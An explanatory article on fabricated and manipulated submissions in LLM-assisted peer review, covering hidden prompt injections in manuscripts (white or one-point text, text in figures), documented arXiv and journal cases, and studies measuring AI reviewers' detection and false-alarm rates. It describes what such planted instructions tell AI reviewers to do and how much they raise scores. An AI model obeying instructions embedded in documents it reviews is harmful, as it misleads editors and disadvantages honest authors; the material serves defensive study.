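# Defences against fabricated or manipulated submissions in LLM-assisted peer review

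## How language models are used in peer review, and what can be wrong with a submission

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Authors submit a manuscript, usually as a PDF. An editor (at a conference, an area chair) sends it to two or more reviewers who know the subject. They write reports on whether the methods are sound and the claims are new, and often give a numerical score. The authors may answer the reports or revise the paper, and the editor or chair then accepts or rejects it. Most reviewers are unpaid and work from the manuscript alone. They seldom see raw data or rerun an experiment, so they largely trust that the authors did what they describe.

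Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take part in peer review. Peer review is LLM-assisted when a model writes, scores, screens or informs some part of the assessment. An AI reviewer is a model, or a system built on one, that reads a submission and returns comments, a score or both. Much of the reason for using one is the number of submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received about 15,000 submissions for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026, and that it needed over 28,000 people to handle the 2026 submissions.

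Some submissions are dishonest in ways that human and AI reviewers can easily miss. A fabricated submission contains invented results, data, proofs or sources. In a manipulated submission, someone has altered the file or the wording to change an AI reviewer's verdict without changing the science. Defences include adding a sentence to the model's instructions, inspecting the file, looking up citations, requesting raw data and relying on a human editor's judgement.

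### Who runs the model

A reviewer can use a model privately by uploading the manuscript to a chatbot and asking about it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) wrote two policies on such use for its 2026 round (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Policy A forbids using LLMs in reviewing. Policy B allows a reviewer to use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish the finished review, but not to ask it for strengths and weaknesses, key points or a draft. The organisers chose to have two policies because their community was split. Of the 74 past reviewers who answered a survey about nearly the same two policies, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule.

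Some reviewers break rules of this kind. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the organisers detected 506 reviewers who had used LLMs after agreeing to Policy A. At another AI conference, in 2025, 21% of reviews were probably AI-generated, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. Rules vary elsewhere. The quantum information conference QIP, in its *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, lets reviewers use generative AI if they disclose it and still read and judge the paper themselves. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) cites figures showing that 46% of the top 100 medical journals prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. When reviewers use LLMs privately, the organisers cannot choose the chatbot or write its instructions, so their defences are limited to checking the file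 before they pass it on and checking the review that comes back.

A venue can also run the model itself. AAAI did so for its 2026 conference, where each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, report that it produced all the AI reviews in under a day at less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) states that "decisions rest solely on humans". In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. This limited what an author could have gained by manipulating the AI review. With no score to inflate, the author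 would have had to get the AI review to omit a weakness that the human reviewers also missed.

Full automation goes further and drops the human reports. No large venue in the sources at hand has done this, but a Harvard team has argued for something near it. Gary King and Steven Worthington run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before submission. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a counterpart to each. GPT-5.5 rated the AI review higher in every pair. Three former journal editors, who saw ten of the pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King and Worthington suggest that some journals could skip routine human review. The author would run the journal's official prompt, then send the editor the paper, the AI review and a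 reply to it.

The comparison rated the quality of the reviews in seven areas, including methods, framing and the handling of sources. None of these areas covered resistance to a dishonest author. The proposal would let anyone with the official prompt revise a paper, honestly or not, until it received a good review. This is presumably one reason why the pair also mention a fresh AI review using prompts that stay private.

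### How a PDF reaches the model

A PDF stores a page as commands that draw characters at set positions, in a set font, size and colour. A program that extracts the text usually keeps only the characters. Its output is the text layer, the file's machine-readable text, which can differ from what the page shows. It can include text that a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page or letters too small to read. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge quoted on Techdirt's *prompt injection* page, warned that an assistant summarising a court brief works from the full text layer, including any text the judge never sees.

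Optical character recognition (OCR) instead reads an image of the page, so it should miss white text. AAAI's system gave the model both the raw file and a structured version made by an OCR tool. The raw file helps the model with notation and layout, but also exposes it to hidden text. AAAI said it had safeguards to detect and flag such attacks and had tested them against known ones, but the FAQ gives no figures for how well they worked.

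An LLM can follow instructions hidden in a paper because it takes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a continuation. That sequence contains both the venue's instructions (review this paper, use these criteria) and the paper itself. Developers mark off the parts and train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but that priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's design prevents it from following instructions in the paper. Lin describes the weakness as an inability to distinguish legitimate document content from instructions embedded in it.

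Security researchers call the exploit prompt injection. A hidden instruction in a manuscript is indirect prompt injection, because it comes inside a document that the user supplies in good faith. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised the average rating from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own informal test, however, hidden instructions changed nothing when the user had explicitly asked the model for criticism.

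A fabricated paper describes an experiment that never happened. Its text layer matches its visible page, so inspecting the file will not reveal the fabrication.

### The hidden-text cases of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported hidden instructions in 17 manuscripts on arXiv, the preprint server where most computer scientists post their papers before or during review. Lin searched for typical phrases on July 7 and found 18 such manuscripts. Ten contained instructions to write a favourable review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. According to Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review* (2025), *Nature* also counted 18, with authors at 44 institutions in 11 countries. Many of the instructions were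 identical, which Lin takes as a sign that authors shared a template. *Nature* traced some of them to a social media post from November 2024.

Eighteen is a minimum, because Lin's search could find only papers that used stock phrases and still contained them in a public file. An author could insert the text for the confidential review and delete it before posting the paper publicly. The count is also not evidence that any of the 18 papers received a better review. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers or in published, peer-reviewed papers.

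By late 2026 that last finding no longer held. In October the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published an article containing an instruction to AI reviewers, written by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor in Montreal, pointed out the instruction on LinkedIn. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026), published on November 20, describes an open investigation, but the publisher had announced the article's retraction the day before.

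Accounts differ on which version of the paper contained the prompt, but the retraction notice resolves most of the disagreement. As quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the journal found the prompt in "the published data availability statement", the short passage where authors explain how to obtain their data. The authors confirmed that they had added it to the revised manuscript. It is unclear from the notice whether the first submission also contained it.

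The confusion probably comes from a second paper. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) opens with a preprint in which Nick Brown, who looks for errors and misconduct in published research, found an instruction inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The journal version does not contain the instruction. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) distinguishes the two cases and, citing the Retraction Watch report, adds that the text in the Taylor & Francis paper was white and one point high.

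In Brown's case the hidden text was gone before publication, as Lin had predicted, so a journal that checked only its final PDFs would have missed it. In the Taylor & Francis case the text survived revision, acceptance and typesetting, and a reader caught it after everyone responsible for checking had missed it. Neither hiding place was sophisticated, and Brown found the text in his case with an ordinary word search of the PDF.

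### Fabrication, manipulation, error and permitted AI writing

A submission is fabricated if it reports something that does not exist, such as an experiment that never took place. Whether it is manipulated depends on what someone did to the file or the wording, and who was meant to benefit. A paper can be both, but a manipulated paper can also be scientifically sound, as when a nervous author hides an instruction to the language model in good work. In an honest error, the experiment took place or the source exists, but the author has described it wrongly.

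Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University classified the guidelines of more than 5,000 journals and found that most permitted AI for writing and editing support, and more than 3,500 required authors to disclose it (Bradford, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*). Most articles with signs of AI text did not disclose any AI use. In a *Nature* survey of 5,000 academics, cited in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026), 28% had used AI to edit their papers and about 8% had used it for a first draft, a translation or summaries of other work. Failing to disclose AI use may break a journal's rules, but it is poor evidence of invented data, and a check that treats machine-sounding prose as a sign of fraud will mostly catch people who wanted help with their English.

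Some cases are close to the line between an error and an invented citation. If reference software merges two entries, a citation can have the right title and the wrong authors. This is an error, because the work exists and a reader can find it. If a chatbot supplied the reference and no such work exists, the citation is invented, even if the author believed it was real. The author's good faith is relevant to the penalty, but readers still have no source to consult.

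An oversold result, where the data are real but the abstract claims too much for them, is harder to classify. Overselling is an old fault that ordinary reviewing is meant to catch. But it meets the definition of manipulation if the author kept rewriting the abstract until a chatbot scored it higher, because the wording changed to influence an AI reviewer while the science stayed the same. The two abstracts might be identical, so no check of the file can distinguish them. Perhaps the best a venue can do is have someone compare the claims with the results.

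Images raise the same problem. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a case report after readers noticed a measuring tape with nonsensical numbers in a photograph of tissue from a patient's lungs. Futurism's *New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper Because Photo of Patient's Insides* reports that the authors said they had used an AI tool only to move the tape and had not known the journal's policy. If so, they meant only to tidy the picture, which makes the case close to an error, but at least the part of the image with the tape shows something that did not exist.

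The most contested case is the author who admits to hiding an instruction in a paper but calls it a trap for lazy reviewers. On this argument, if the venue bans AI reviewing, the instruction can only affect reviews by people who break the rule. Lin rejects this defence because all the instructions he found favoured the author. He argues that a real trap would make the model do something conspicuous and useless to the author, such as review a different paper. ICML's organisers set a trap of this kind by hiding text in the PDFs they sent to reviewers.

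A better argument for tolerating manipulation comes from economic theory. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* models referees who can delegate to an inexpensive AI. If the AI reviews poorly and every referee delegates, the market for papers collapses. If authors can manipulate the AI but face a moderate chance of detection, only those with weak papers take the risk. Detection then gives referees some information about quality, and they go back to reading some papers themselves. This argument concerns the system as a whole. It hardly excuses individual authors, because in the model those who hide instructions are the ones with weak papers.

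There is no agreement on how serious an offence it is to hide prompts in a submission. Lin classes hidden prompts as a questionable research practice, which is less serious than outright misconduct, partly because many authors may have copied them without much thought. ICML is harsher. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues list prompt injection as abuse of the review process and warn that if a paper contains it, the conference may reject every paper by any of its authors without review.

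### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and precision

Most of the defences put an integrity flag on a submission, a mark that it may be fabricated or manipulated. Three numbers describe how well a defence works. The catch rate is the share of fabricated or manipulated submissions that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound submissions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged submissions that are fabricated or manipulated.

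Take an invented example, a conference with 1,000 submissions of which 20 are bad.

| | Bad | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. But only 18 of the 67 flagged submissions are correctly flagged, a precision of about 27%, so nearly three in four of the flagged authors have done nothing wrong.

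Precision depends on how common bad papers are, but the other two rates need not. Researchers often test a check on a set that is half bad. With 500 bad papers and 500 sound ones, the same check would flag 450 of the bad papers and 25 of the sound ones, so its precision would be about 95% even though the check itself had not improved. High precision on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of how the check would perform at a real conference, where false alarms are the main problem. If nearly all of AAAI's 22,977 papers were sound, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag roughly 1,150 sound ones.

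## Instructing an AI reviewer to look for fabricated research

The easiest defence against fabricated papers to adopt is an instruction in the reviewing prompt that tells the AI reviewer to watch for invented results. A venue can add one in minutes, and authors don't have to supply anything new. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of this defence in *BadScientist*. They had one language model write papers about experiments that never took place, and had three others review them with and without such an instruction. With the instruction, the best reviewer caught about four in five of the fabricated papers but also flagged almost half of the genuine ones. The other two did little or no better than guessing.

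### How the fabricated papers scored

Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the papers. It proposed 25 topics in AI research, and for each one it invented results, made figures and tables from them and wrote a manuscript. The team kept the manuscripts that compiled and had the sections, figures and references of a normal conference paper.

There were six setups, with about 100 papers in each. Five each used one kind of misleading presentation: exaggerated gains over earlier methods, comparisons chosen to flatter the new method, a show of statistical rigour, a very polished presentation, or a proof with a hidden gap. The sixth used all five. Polish, which is harmless in an honest paper, was misleading here because the results were invented.

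GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers, received no feedback from them and hid no instructions in the files. The results therefore apply to an author who does not try to get round a particular reviewer. An adaptive attack would presumably do better.

The reviewers were three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Each read the manuscript once, filled in the same review form and gave an overall score. They could not search the literature or run code. The panel's score was the unweighted average of the three, and a paper counted as accepted if that score reached a threshold.

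The team derived two values for the threshold by running the same panel on 200 real submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference that publishes its reviews and decisions. At the stricter threshold, 7, the panel's acceptance rate came closest to the conference's own rate of 31.73%. The looser threshold, 6.667, was the lowest score at which human reviewers had accepted an estimated half of the real submissions with that score or higher. If the models score in whole numbers, the two thresholds differ by one point in the panel's total (21 and 20).

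| Misleading presentation | Accepted at stricter threshold | Accepted at looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Show of statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hidden proof gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
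| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The acceptance rates at the stricter threshold are best compared with 31.73%, roughly the share of genuine submissions that the panel would accept. The least successful fabricated papers were accepted about as often as genuine ones, and papers with exaggerated gains twice as often. This comparison is rough because, with only 200 calibration papers, the team's bound on the sampling error is about 11 percentage points, so the panel might accept more than 40% of ICLR submissions. The 67.0% rate for exaggerated gains is well above that, but the rates for flattering comparisons and hidden proof gaps are not.

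The 82.0% is the highest of the twelve acceptance figures. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that it is an outcome of AI review, not an acceptance rate at any conference. No human reviewed the fabricated papers. The looser threshold is linked to human decisions, but the team estimated that link from genuine submissions, and it may not hold for papers whose impressive results are invented.

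### Concerns that did not lower the score

The reviewers sometimes raised concerns about integrity even when they were not instructed to look for fabrication. GPT-5 read each written review and recorded whether it contained such a concern. Depending on the setup, o3 raised one for 26% to 51% of the fabricated papers, while the other two models never exceeded 9%.

Even when a model questioned whether a paper's results were real, it often gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance. Jiang and colleagues call this a concern-acceptance conflict. Depending on the setup, o3 gave such scores to between 25.8% (flattering comparisons) and 52.0% (show of statistics) of the papers it had doubts about. For o4-mini, the share reached 100% in three of the six setups.

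The 100% figure for o4-mini is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on very few papers. The model raised a concern about only 4.7% of the papers (four or five) in the exaggerated-gains setup and about two in the show-of-statistics setup. The figures for o3 are better evidence because they rest on some 20 to 50 papers per setup.

In their overall scores, the AI reviewers seem to have treated suspected fabrication as one consideration among many, whereas a human referee who suspected invented data would be unlikely to recommend acceptance because the writing was clear. Exaggerated gains may make this worse, because they make a paper look important even as they arouse suspicion. An editor who sees only the average score will miss the warning. Jiang and colleagues propose score-flag coupling, under which a flagged paper cannot be accepted until a senior reviewer clears it, but the usefulness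 of any such rule depends on how often the flags are right.

### Adding a compulsory fabrication check

The team then tried two prompt-level defences. In Review-with-Detection, the model wrote a normal review and also had to label the paper as either supported or a fabrication risk, quoting lines as evidence. In Detection-Only, the model gave only the label and the evidence. The test set was 100 papers, half of them real ICLR 2025 submissions and half fabricated papers from the earlier experiment.

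| Model | Check within a review: catch rate | Check within a review: false-alarm rate | Check alone: catch rate | Check alone: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.6% | 44.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.0% | 8.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |

A detector that flagged papers by coin toss would have a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 50% each, so a detector should be judged by the gap between the two rates. Only o3 had a large gap, and only when it checked for fabrication while writing a review. When o3 only looked for fabrication, it flagged nearly every paper. GPT-4.1 labelled every paper as supported when it also had to write a review. In both versions of the test, o4-mini flagged genuine papers more often than fabricated ones.

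With about 50 papers of each kind, even o3's better result is imprecise. A standard 95% interval is about 69% to 90% for its catch rate and about 32% to 59% for its false-alarm rate. The wording of the task may also have inflated the false-alarm rate. The models had to look for material that was fabricated or "empirically unsupported", and many honest papers claim more than their data support. If a model correctly flagged such a paper as unsupported, the test would still count a false alarm.

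The catch rates may also overstate how well the reviewer detects fabrication, because GPT-5 wrote all the fabricated papers and ordinary conference authors wrote the genuine ones. A reviewer could have told many of them apart by style without noticing anything wrong with the results. A fairer test would include papers that a language model wrote about real experiments, but this set had none.

The compulsory check also raised the share of papers in which at least one reviewer raised an integrity concern, from 57.3% to 86.0%. The acceptance rate rose too, from 28.0% to 44.0% at the stricter threshold and from 37.0% to 58.0% at the looser one. Jiang and colleagues call this paradoxical, and it could be read as a sign that the check led the panel to accept more fabricated papers.

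That reading goes too far, because the published totals don't separate genuine papers from fabricated ones. The figures appear to cover all 100 papers, including the 50 genuine ones, since 37.0% of the 50 fabricated papers would be 18.5, which isn't a whole number. The 16 additional acceptances at the stricter threshold could all be genuine papers, which would mean the decisions got better, or all fabricated, which would mean they got worse.

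Only 50 of the 100 papers were genuine, so at least 8 of the 58 papers the panel accepted at the looser threshold were fabricated. Reviewers raised concerns about 86 papers, including at least 36 of the genuine ones. At the stricter threshold the panel accepted 44 papers, and since 44 and 86 add up to 130, it must have accepted at least 30 papers despite a concern. Some of those acceptances may have been correct, because reviewers can wrongly suspect a genuine paper.

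The 86.0% figure is based on GPT-5's classification of the reviews' text, which did not always match the formal label. With the check in place, o3's reviews raised concerns about 84.0% of the papers but labelled only about 63% of them a fabrication risk. A venue adopting this check would have to decide whether a concern in the text counts as an integrity flag or only the label does.

### What the false alarms would mean at a conference

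On the balanced test, about 65% of o3's flags were correct when the check was part of a review. That share would be much lower at a conference, where fabricated papers are presumably far rarer. If 200 of 10,000 submissions (2%) were fabricated, o3 would, at the measured rates, flag about 163 of the fabricated papers and 4,400 of the 9,800 sound ones. About 3.6% of its flags, or one in 28, would be correct.

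The check on its own would do worse. It would flag 196 of the fabricated papers and more than 8,200 sound ones, so 2.3% of the flagged papers would be fabricated, compared with 2% of papers picked at random.

The 2% is an assumption, because nobody knows the real share of fabricated submissions. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), which simulates a conference, uses 3.3% and cites survey estimates in support. With that share, the precision of o3's check within a review rises to about 5.8%. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the exact share. If 2% of submissions are fabricated and the catch rate stays the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 44.9% to about 1.7% before half the flags were correct.

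The check would have some value for choosing which papers to examine. Among the roughly 5,440 papers that o3 did not flag, about 37 would be fabricated, which is 0.7% instead of 2%. But someone would still have to examine more than 4,500 flagged papers, with only lines quoted from the manuscript as evidence. Jiang and colleagues warn that unpaid reviewers would have to do this work. They also expect false flags to fall disproportionately on authors whose prose differs from the text the models were trained on, such as non-native English speakers.

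### Why averaging more AI reviewers does not help

Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging across more reviewers makes a panel more consistent, but fabricated research can still fool such a panel consistently.

The proof concerns the random variation in a model's scores. Suppose that $M$ reviewers each score a paper on a scale whose top and bottom are $R$ points apart, and that each reviewer's score has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\mu$ be the panel's expected score, meaning the average it would reach over endless repeated reviews, and let $\gamma$ be the distance between $\mu$ and the acceptance threshold. If the reviewers' random errors are independent, then

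$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \le e^{-kM}, \quad \text{where } k = \frac{3\gamma^2}{2(3\sigma^2 + R\gamma)}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks exponentially as $M$ grows, but a "wrong decision" in this formula is one that differs from the decision the panel would make at $\mu$, its own expected score, whether or not the paper is sound. If $\mu$ is on the wrong side of the threshold, the bound shows that a larger panel will misjudge the paper more reliably.

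In an invented example, a fabricated paper deserves a 2 out of 10, but its made-up results impress all the reviewers, and their expected score is 7.5. The threshold is 7, so $\gamma$ is 0.5. On a scale from 1 to 10, $R$ is 9, and with a variance of 1 the bound is $e^{-0.05M}$. For three reviewers this is 0.86, so the panel might well reject the paper by luck. For a hundred reviewers it is below 0.007, so they would accept the paper more than 99% of the time, because averaging reduces their random error but not the 5.5 points of error they share.

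Even the random errors may not be independent. All three reviewers in *BadScientist* come from one company and may well share training data and habits of judgement. If the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average score from $M$ reviewers is $\sigma^2[\rho + (1-\rho)/M]$. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of three cuts the variance by a third, compared with two thirds for independent reviewers, and no panel can cut it by more than half. *BadScientist* tested the bound in a simulation of 5,000 papers, and it held. However, the simulated reviewers were independent and scored around a known true quality, so the simulation excluded shared error.

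A venue can also pool the reviewers' findings instead of averaging their scores, so that a problem counts if any reviewer notices it. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran general-purpose models and two commercial review tools on them. The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, while all the systems together caught 93.

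Pooling helps only when different reviewers notice different things. In *BadScientist* they mostly didn't. o3 alone raised a concern about 38.4% of the papers with exaggerated gains, and the whole panel raised one about 39.5%. Pooling also adds together all the reviewers' false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

### Known errors and newer models

The three reviewer models in *BadScientist* were several generations out of date by late 2026. No known study has repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so it is unclear how well current models detect fabricated papers. The closest evidence comes from tests in which a model searches a paper for errors that the testers already know about.

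The 2025 results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 91 real errors from 83 published or posted papers. The original authors had acknowledged each error, and each was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Models were asked to list every error and its location. The best model was again o3, which found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. The 6.1% probably understates o3's precision somewhat, because the scoring counted any reported error that was not on the benchmark's list as false. Repeated runs seldom found the same errors. In the category closest to misconduct, duplicated or manipulated images, o3 found nothing in four attempts, although GPT-4.1 found 44.4%.

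Other researchers plant the errors themselves, which gives them more cases and a definite answer for each. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models insert 713 errors into papers accepted at ICML 2025, each meant to invalidate a central claim. GPT-5 did best, including the error among its suspect passages 39.1% of the time when it could name ten and 19.2% when it could name three. Xi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 missed planted flaws when asked for a general review but did better when asked specifically to find errors. This somewhat supports giving a model a narrow task, although the narrow task in *BadScientist* made o3 flag almost everything.

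Newer models do much better, and detailed instructions help most of them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with a 978-line prompt listing specific checks of the mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. The table gives the share of errors each model found.

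| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The actions a prompt leads the model to take seem to matter more than the prompt's length. A concise version of the detailed prompt raised GPT-5.5's detection rate to 68.9% on astrophysics papers, though it lowered the rate to 76.1% on machine learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On the astrophysics papers, it read each file and wrote a reply when given the one-sentence request. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations, and its detection rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0%.

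These instructions called for checks that a reviewer can settle from the manuscript, such as whether a percentage follows from the numbers in a table. Reviewers often can't tell from the manuscript whether a paper is fabricated, because someone who invents a whole dataset can make the table, text and abstract agree perfectly. Planted errors usually make one part of a genuine paper contradict another. The benchmark in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) consists of contradictions inserted in this way, so a model could find all of them and still miss a fabricated paper that is internally consistent.

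Real errors don't single out dishonest papers either. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer, Skepthical, which runs code and computer algebra to test a paper's claims. It raised 106 problems on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judges (themselves mostly language models) found only 2.8% clearly false. That is a good result for a tool that helps authors fix mistakes, but if an ordinary preprint has several genuine faults, finding one is weak evidence that the research was fabricated. The 2.8% can't be compared with the 44.9% of genuine papers that o3 flagged in *BadScientist*, because it is a share of comments, not papers.

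Omissions are even harder to detect. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors escaped every system, and in all seven he had deleted something instead of altering it. In one, he removed the study's preregistration details and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. No system flagged the missing information, which a careful referee would want before trusting the result.

Reviews by newer models have improved in other respects too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human review for 48.6% of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. These judgments measured general quality, and a thoughtful, well-written review can still take a fabricated paper's results at face value.

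Two 2026 studies come closer to testing whether AI reviewers can detect fabrication. In one, *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same problems. AI reviewers that read the full text ranked the human paper higher in at most 68.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the AI-generated papers reported experiments that an AI system had run, so the task was to recognise machine-made research rather than invented results.

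*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) tested a trained detector on invented results, rather than an instruction to an AI reviewer. The detector relies mainly on a mismatch within fabricated tables, where the titles, headings and row labels tend to score as conventional under a language model while the numbers beside them score as unusual. A classifier combines this mismatch with simpler signs, such as values that repeat too often or rise too smoothly. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, it caught 93.3% of papers fabricated by GPT-4o, whose papers it had been trained on, but only 21.8% of those fabricated by GPT-5.2.

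Even this weaker result compares well with o3's. If GPT-5.2 had written the 200 fabricated papers in the same 10,000-paper conference, Huang and colleagues' detector would flag about 44 of them and 530 sound papers, a precision of nearly 8%. It would miss more than three quarters of the fabricated papers, but an editor would have fewer than 600 flagged papers to examine, instead of the more than 4,500 flagged by o3. The fall in the detection rate from 93.3% to 21.8% also suggests that a detector trained on one model's fabrications needs new examples whenever fabricators switch to another model.

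The main difficulty is that the manuscript often lacks the evidence needed to judge whether the research is sound, and better reviewers may not be able to overcome this. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of research by AI systems, in which half the cases were sound and half had hidden methodological failures. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. When the auditors also had the records of how the work was done, which provenance checks rely on, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

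## Instructing an AI reviewer to look for hidden instructions

An AI reviewer has a better chance of finding a hidden instruction than an invented result, because the instruction is in the text it receives. A few sentences in the reviewing prompt can tell the model that the paper may contain commands, and that it should report and ignore them. This works only if the model receives the hidden text, recognises it as a command, and then judges the paper as if the text were absent. In tests, models usually received simple hidden instructions and often recognised them, but they sometimes reported an instruction and still gave the paper an inflated score. They missed most instructions that were written to avoid detection.

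### Whether the model receives the text

A model can neither report nor be influenced by hidden text it never receives. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, put white text and tiny text into PDFs and checked which tools passed it on. ChatGPT, the Python library PyMuPDF and Mistral's OCR tool all passed it on when given the PDF. Google's Gemini website did not, and neither did Mistral's tool when given an image of the page. An OCR tool therefore protects a reviewer only if it works from an image.

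A model's exposure to hidden instructions can depend on how it receives the paper. The Gemini website did not pick up the hidden text. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, however, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted the text from PDFs before sending it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one hidden instruction raised the average score the model gave by 1.91 points on a ten-point scale.

Some manipulation contains no instructions. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, altered figures in ways that people would not notice, which raised small open models' total scores across eight ratings by 9 to 14 points out of 80. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment that changed only how papers presented their evidence and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Telling an AI reviewer to look for hidden instructions is unlikely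 to help with either.

### Whether the model recognises a command

Zhou and colleagues tested this defence with a single prompt that asked the model to state whether a paper contained manipulative text, quote any such text and then score the paper. They used 100 submissions to ICLR 2025 and DeepSeek-Chat, the most easily manipulated of the three main models they compared. Each paper contained a hidden instruction that the team had refined using the model's scores. Without a defence, every paper scored 10, compared with an average of 7.06 for the clean versions. With the prompt, the model reported 99 of the 100 instructions and quoted 91 in full.

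The model would probably do worse than 99% on unfamiliar wording. The defence prompt listed phrases to look for, and several came from the instruction the team had used as the starting point for its attacks.

Zhao and colleagues ran a wider range of tests, in which a language model only had to decide whether a paper contained manipulation.

| Test | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, with two attacked papers for every clean one | 100% | 100% |
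| 17 real preprints with hidden instructions | 64.7% | 0% |
| 200 papers with ten unusually indirect instructions | 95% | 0% |
| 100 papers with meaningless-looking strings that raise scores | 75% | 8% |
| 30 clean papers about attacks on machine learning | not applicable | 0% |

The real preprints came from Lin's 2025 search. GPT-4o missed six of the 17, and Zhao and colleagues describe the hidden instructions in those six as more indirect. They seem to be the ones that recommended acceptance or gave the model an outline of the review, since Lin had found three of each.

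Zhou and colleagues measured how much each kind changes the average score given by a reviewer with no defence. They inserted one real example of each kind into the 100 papers. The table gives the results.

| Hidden instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a favourable review | −0.11 | +0.66 | +0.05 |
| Recommend acceptance | +0.04 | +0.92 | +0.82 |
| Both | +1.91 | +2.80 | +0.20 |
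| Follow an outline | +0.67 | +1.38 | +1.24 |

The plain request for a favourable review had almost no effect on GPT-5, but the recommendation and the outline had a clear effect. If the latter two are the kinds that GPT-4o missed, a detection prompt may work best on instructions that would have had little effect on a strong reviewer anyway. It would help a weaker reviewer such as DeepSeek-Chat more, because the blunter instructions had a large effect on that model.

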